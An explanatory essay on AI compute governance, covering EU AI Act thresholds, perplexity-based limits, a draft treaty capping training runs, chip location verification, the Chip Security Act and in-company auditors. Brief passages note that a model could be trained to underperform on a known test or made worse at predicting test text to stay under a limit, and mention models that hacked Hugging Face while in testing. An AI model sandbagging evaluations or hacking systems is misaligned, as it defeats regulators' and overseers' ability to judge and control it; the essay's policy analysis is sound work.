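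The provider calculates its own training compute. It can use either the size of the model and the amount of training text, or the number of chips and how heavily they were used, and it must tell the Commission which method it chose, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Near the threshold, small differences in chip utilization can determine whether the presumption applies. If a company ran 3,200 H100s for 90 days at an average of 35% of their peak speed, the total would be about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, while an average of 45% would bring it to 1.1 × 10^25, above it. Only the developer's records would show which figure was right, unless regulators had some technical way to check.

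### What the count misses

The compute count does not measure efficiency, so the presumption covers the original GPT-4 but not the updated DeepSeek-R1, a far more capable model trained with about a fifth of the compute. As algorithms improve, more models like R1 will fall below the threshold. The Commission can designate such models individually or change the threshold.

Distillation causes a similar problem. The Commission's guidelines count the original model's compute as well as the compute used for distillation, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). If a company uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and 10^24 FLOP to distil it, the total is 2.1 × 10^25. This works when a company distils its own model, but one that secretly trained on a rival model's answers would probably not declare it, and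 might not know how much compute the rival used.

The thresholds also exclude compute used after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that developers can get more ability out of a model by letting it reason for longer or try many times. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 10% of attempts, and a program can recognise a correct solution. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, with no change in training compute. Ansari suggests that a developer might need only 10^24 training FLOP for an ability that would otherwise take 10^26. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and running the model many times also costs money, but extra compute after training can reduce the training compute needed for a given ability. Software that lets a model use tools and keep notes can add further abilities that aren't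 reflected in its training compute.

Sara Hooker, whom Ansari cites, argues that the link between training compute and risk is too unstable to base rules on. Others, including Ansari, would keep compute thresholds to identify models that deserve a closer look. Keeping them seems better, because regulators have little other information before training starts.

### Other ways to decide who is covered

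A law could instead apply to companies above a certain size. Officials can check revenue against audited accounts, and a university that trains one large model wouldn't have to hire a compliance department. But a start-up may have little revenue until its first model goes on sale, so a revenue test alone could miss that model's release. CSIS notes that American bills often combine a compute threshold with a test of revenue or training cost.

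Testing what a model can do comes closest to measuring what regulators care about. Officials in China have shown that they can put dozens of services a month through some kind of test before launch, although checking answers to a list of questions is much easier than finding out whether a model can break into a company's network. Testing also requires an existing model, so the results come too late to determine what precautions the developer should take at the start of training. A developer could also train a model to do badly on a known test. A reasonable compromise is to use compute to determine which developers must test their models, and to base any further requirements on the results. The EU rules work roughly like this, except that the developer runs most of the tests.

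On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits, which a developer could pass only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported that the suggested yardstick was perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next)

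If a model gives the right token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. A perfect predictor would score 1. Better algorithms lower perplexity even when training uses no more FLOP, so this measure would reflect some of the progress that a compute threshold misses.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. He objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is serious because reinforcement learning, which doesn't aim at predicting text, can make a model much better at hacking while hardly changing its perplexity. A company could also stay within a limit by making its model slightly worse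 at predicting the test text. Perplexity might still be useful alongside other measures, but companies could easily get around a law that relied on it alone.

### Access to a market

China and the EU both get their power over developers from the customers in their territory. Apple accepted a government filter because it wanted to sell AI features to Chinese iPhone owners. OpenAI and Anthropic answer the Commission's questions because they do business in Europe and could be fined 3% of their turnover. A developer that doesn't need those customers has much less reason to comply.

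Market controls work well against harms that grow with a product's audience. China mainly wants to keep forbidden political content away from the public, and a chatbot that the public can't use does little to spread it. These controls work much less well against harm that needs only one user, or none. The models that hacked Hugging Face, for example, were still in testing. A thief who stole a model's weights would not file with the CAC before using them, and neither the Commission nor the US government could recall the copies.

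Models that a company keeps for its own use are also hard to regulate. China exempts them from filing, and their position in the EU is less clear. Ansari cites an analysis by Matteo Pistillo which concludes that the Act covers internal use with only narrow exceptions, but regulators have hardly begun to work out how to apply it. A company could therefore use a very capable model for months to do research or build its successor without needing approval in either place, and the EU would not require approval even after release.

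The EU's early notice comes closest to controlling production, because the Commission can learn that a company is training a very large model and start asking about the risks. But the Commission can't stop the training run by withholding a licence, and a developer with no plans to offer the model in Europe doesn't have to send the notice.

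## Proposals to cap training through monitored chips

Neither China nor the European Union can prevent a training run by refusing the company a licence. Some researchers want governments to agree on a maximum size for training runs and have inspectors check compliance. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of such an agreement, based partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a much fuller draft, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

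One proposed international agreement would stop work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until developers can do it safely, which might take decades. Its proponents think superintelligence could cause human extinction. They concede that governments don't have the political will to sign the agreement today.

### What the draft would limit

| Training run | Rule |
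|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval before it starts |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Over 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The draft would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, an amount of compute that takes 320 H100s 90 days to produce and costs about $2 million in rent. DeepSeek-V3 used more than three times this limit, and Grok 4 used 500 times as much. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed it. People could keep using these models, many of which anyone can download, but could not train them much further.

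For a run that needs approval, the developer would have to provide its training code, access to its data and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing at the training site. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. An international technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also allow larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

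### Registered clusters and inspections

Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to house them at a registered site open to inspectors. Chips would count toward the same total if they were in the same building, shared a fast connection or worked on the same job. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models.

The figure of 16 comes from the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their top speed for 8-bit arithmetic would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At the slower speed used for the earlier examples, reaching 10^24 would take five years.

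Governments would have 120 days to find and register all these clusters, though the search for those with 16 to 100 chips is expected to take two years, according to an appendix to the draft. Owners would have to give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as working until someone certified its destruction. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and countries outside the agreement generally couldn't buy any. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, might accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

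A member that suspected a hidden site could ask for a "challenge inspection". The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and no country would face more than 20 inspections a year. But an executive council would have to approve each one by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. As drafted, either could block an inspection on its own territory.

If an inspection were blocked, the other side would have to rely on its intelligence services. The draft lets members use sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes against anyone they have credible evidence is trying to build superintelligence. A blocked inspection could therefore become dangerous quickly, and it would be safer if the country under suspicion had no vote on it.

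### The ban on some research

A limit on compute alone would weaken every year as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues warn that developers could eventually build dangerous models on home computers.

The draft would restrict research on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on decentralised training, and on better AI chips and ways to make them. Members couldn't fund, teach or publish research in the prohibited categories. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

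To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in the organisations most likely to do forbidden work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that the main AI conferences attract about 70,000 people. Governments could plausibly track the most important few thousand. But three people with a new idea and a few ordinary computers would be very hard to notice, as Scher and colleagues partly concede. In the United States, a ban on publishing would also face the free-speech objections that Bernstein raised against the encryption rules.

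The research ban looks like the weakest part of the proposal, and the chip limits depend on it.

### Finding the chips

Inspectors would first need to know where the world's AI chips are. Sales records are the best starting point, because few companies make the chips or build them into servers. Even a secret government project has probably bought its chips from one of these companies. Inspectors could compare the sales records with the register and visit owners whose numbers don't match.

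Satellites and electricity records can reveal large sites, but not a cluster of 16 chips, which uses about as much power as 20 American homes. An owner might try to hide a large cluster inside a factory that already uses a lot of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting places such as aluminium smelters.

A chip can also help to prove its own location, because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took:

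greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply two milliseconds after sending a request, the chip must be within 300 km. It can't be in Beijing, because a signal would need about 30 milliseconds to get there and back. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer unless somebody has copied the chip's key or moved it out of the chip.

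Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that verifying chips' locations would take several dozen servers around the world and cost less than $1 million over several years. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the research centre CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to show that a chip has not gone to China, but not to identify the building it is in. The method also works only for chips that respond, and a chip that doesn't may have been smuggled or just switched off by its owner.

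On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free tracking software, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses server data and signal delays to track chips, and already covers more than 100,000 of them. Those chips provide very roughly 1% of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will start.

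### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require something similar. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require the Commerce Department to ensure that every advanced AI chip sent abroad has a way to show whether it has been diverted to a country such as China.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported that the bill mandates location verification, but the committee's version gives the Commerce Department discretion. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) points out that this version doesn't require companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch, and that Commerce could waive some of the rules.

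*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a passage that would let Commerce rely on periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them, so inspections should be random or at very short notice. This seems right, and the quoted passage would not stop Commerce from choosing surprise visits.

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed Foster's account. Its announcement about Fleet Intelligence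 two weeks later makes his account more believable.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes growing support for the bill in November. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reported that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill. It is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

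The March version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, so it might not apply until the end of 2027. The requirement would make smuggling harder but wouldn't limit training, because it covers only exported chips and doesn't require anyone to report what the chips are computing.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Enforcing a training limit also requires a way to tell training from other work. Cloud companies already have some of the information needed, including which customers rented which chips, for how long, and how much data moved between the chips. Ansari cites software that used such signals to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy.

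Software that classifies 95% of jobs correctly can still produce mostly false alarms if few of the jobs are training runs. If 100 of 10,000 jobs are training runs and the software gets 5% of each kind wrong, it will catch 95 training runs but also flag 495 other jobs, so about five out of six alarms will be false. Nobody has systematically tested how well such software works when a customer is trying to fool it.

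Cloud companies can also check who their customers are and warn the authorities when a customer's total use approaches a limit. A customer could avoid this by splitting the work among companies that don't share their records. Training BLOOM, an open model from 2022, took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which a customer could divide into 58 pieces of 10^22. Chips that the developer owns don't appear in these records.

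Inspectors at a registered site have better options, such as making the owner connect the chips with slow cables. This would hinder training more than answering users' requests, because training usually moves far more data between chips. Decentralised training methods weaken this approach, which is one reason the draft would restrict research on them.

Inspectors could also rerun part of the declared work. During training, the owner would regularly save the weights and give the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy. The inspectors would then pick some segments of the training run at random, repeat them from the saved weights, and check whether they got the same result.

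Inspectors have to rerun more of the work when less of it has been falsely reported. If 500 of 1,000 equal segments are false, rerunning five gives a 97% chance of finding at least one. If only ten are false, inspectors would have to rerun about 300 for the same chance, using 30% as much computing as the original work. The records also have to account for all of the chips' time, or the owner could omit a forbidden run. Ansari says these methods still need research before anyone could use them on frontier training runs.

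### Functions built into the chip

Much of the monitoring would be easier if the chips kept reliable records themselves. In principle, a chip could count its own operations and sign the total. An H100 already has counters that track operations, but Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, not to stop an owner from changing the numbers.

A stronger design adds a smaller "guarantee processor" to the AI chip in a sealed enclosure, so that all data going in or out passes through it. If someone opened the enclosure, the processor would erase its secret keys. The processor could count the chip's operations and sign a statement that the chip had not taken part in a training run above the limit, without revealing the model or the data. It could also require a licence that expires. In a related proposal from RAND, a research institute, a chip whose licence had run out would slow to 1% of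 its normal speed.

Nobody had built this design or tested it against physical attack when Ansari wrote in April 2026. Checking everything that passes through might also slow the chip down, and nobody has published an estimate of the slowdown.

Security is the hardest part, because the owner has the chip and plenty of time to study it. A company trying to save money would probably give up, but a government with a good laboratory could defeat the protection on individual chips. Doing so for thousands of chips would be slow and expensive. Ansari is more worried that a government could secretly alter a chip's design before production, which would affect every copy. Ansari thinks that for a treaty, tampering only has to leave evidence inspectors can find, as it does with the IAEA's seals.

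Ansari reviewed 20 ways of controlling AI through hardware and found that those a treaty needs most are generally the least developed.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' records, power monitoring, site inspections, export controls |
| Needs engineering work | Customer checks, location by signal delay, a chip register |
| Needs research | Counters that owners can't falsify, proof of training, built-in off switches |
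| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments approve them electronically |

Of the measures a treaty would need, site inspection is the main one that governments could start now. For functions built into chips, Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues of 18 months to four years for development, then about four more years before enough chips had them. If companies started at the end of 2026, enough chips would have the functions between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari estimates that governments could lose the power to impose such functions between 2032 and 2036, as chipmaking spreads to more countries and decentralised training improves. The functions could therefore arrive too late even if the engineering went well.

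Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about chips that inspectors already track, and think adding the functions to them might take only one or two years. Until then, their draft would rely on people at the site. If inspectors couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

### The problem of hidden chips

Showing that a country has no secret cluster is much harder than inspecting the clusters it has declared. The number of chips someone would have to hide depends on the training limit and on how long they are willing to wait for the run to finish. The table uses the same chip speed as the earlier examples. Its last column applies Scher and colleagues' rough judgements to the number of chips needed for a one-year run.

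| Limit in FLOP | H100s to reach it in 90 days | H100s to reach it in a year | Finding the one-year cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 80 | Possibly quite difficult |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 800 | Unclear |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 8,000 | Probably fairly easy |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 80,000 | Easy |

The draft's limit is among the hardest to enforce. By the end of 2025, smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100 chips into China, more than 8,000 times what someone would need to break the limit by training slowly. A hidden stock would also stay useful for as long as the chips worked, because old chips lose their value when training runs keep growing, and a fixed limit would stop that growth.

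Scher and colleagues partly address the risk of cheating by setting the limit well below the level they consider dangerous, so one secret run slightly above it wouldn't be a disaster. Secretly training a model like Grok 4 would take 160,000 H100s for 90 days, and inspectors would have a good chance of finding them. The agreement could therefore survive some cheating, as long as the research ban stopped small runs from becoming much more capable.

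People are probably the best source of information on hidden chips. A secret cluster needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, and any of them might talk. The draft would protect informants from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. In 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would give informants on chip smuggling 10 to 30% of the fines the government collects, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

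### Objections to an international cap

The chips already in use are a serious obstacle. They lack the tracking software a treaty would need, and Scher and colleagues admit that owners could decline to install it. The problem would not shrink as new, monitored chips outnumber the old ones, because a cheat needs only a certain number of unmonitored chips, however many monitored ones exist.

Foreign customers might also stop buying chips that report to a government. A company in Indonesia could buy from Huawei instead, which would give Huawei more money to improve its chips. Ansari cites a model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up innovation in the rival country. This is a strong objection to tracking rules that apply only to American chips, although Huawei currently makes far too few chips to replace Nvidia's. It matters less for a treaty that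 includes China, since Huawei's chips would be subject to the same rules.

Governments would also have to give up some control over their own infrastructure. Some of these proposals would let foreigners switch off a member's chips, a power the IAEA doesn't have over reactors. Designers have suggested requiring a majority of governments to approve any shutdown, but nobody has worked out the details. Governments might also fear attacks on registered data centres, like those on Iran's nuclear sites, and Scher and colleagues say openly that chips in fewer places are easier to disable.

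The monitoring could also threaten freedom at home by letting governments watch researchers and see how companies use their computers. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think the alternative is worse, since superintelligence could give enormous power to ten people or fewer. Only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon will find this argument convincing.

The last objection is that no single country can limit AI development. Scher and colleagues largely agree. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months, which fits the measured lag of open-weight models. If China paused too but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years. A cap therefore needs both countries from the start. The United States would have to give up its lead, and China would have to let American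 inspectors into its data centres.

The draft may also be out of date in letting people keep running existing models. It allows this because in August 2025 those models didn't seem able to do much to advance AI research. Scher and colleagues warned that if models could do a large part of that research, inspectors would have to check what existing models were being used for as well as whether anyone was training new ones. The waiting period that Amodei proposed in November 2026 suggests that the leading companies already take this possibility seriously.

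### Auditors inside a few companies

Governments might not need new chips or a worldwide register to limit only the largest training runs. On current trends, a frontier run takes well over a million H100s for 90 days, and only a few companies have that many. Auditors could work inside those companies, much as two resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission work at each American nuclear plant.

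An auditor with access to the company's schedules, budgets and engineers would almost certainly notice a project of that size. The engineers would also know the purpose of the training run, which a counter in a chip cannot record. Governments could start these audits within months, and a country could conduct them at home without waiting for a treaty, as Amodei has proposed for the United States.

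An agreement between the United States and China would require each side to admit the other's auditors or trust its reports. Companies would worry that foreign auditors might steal their methods. Auditors who spend years in one company can also become too friendly with its staff, so governments would have to rotate them regularly. Auditors would not see a secret state project, so intelligence services would still have to look for large undeclared sites.

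This might be enough to enforce a limit of 10^27 FLOP, because the undeclared sites would need tens of thousands of chips to exceed it, even if their owners were willing to wait a year. It wouldn't be enough for the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, which someone could exceed in a year with ten servers in an ordinary office building.
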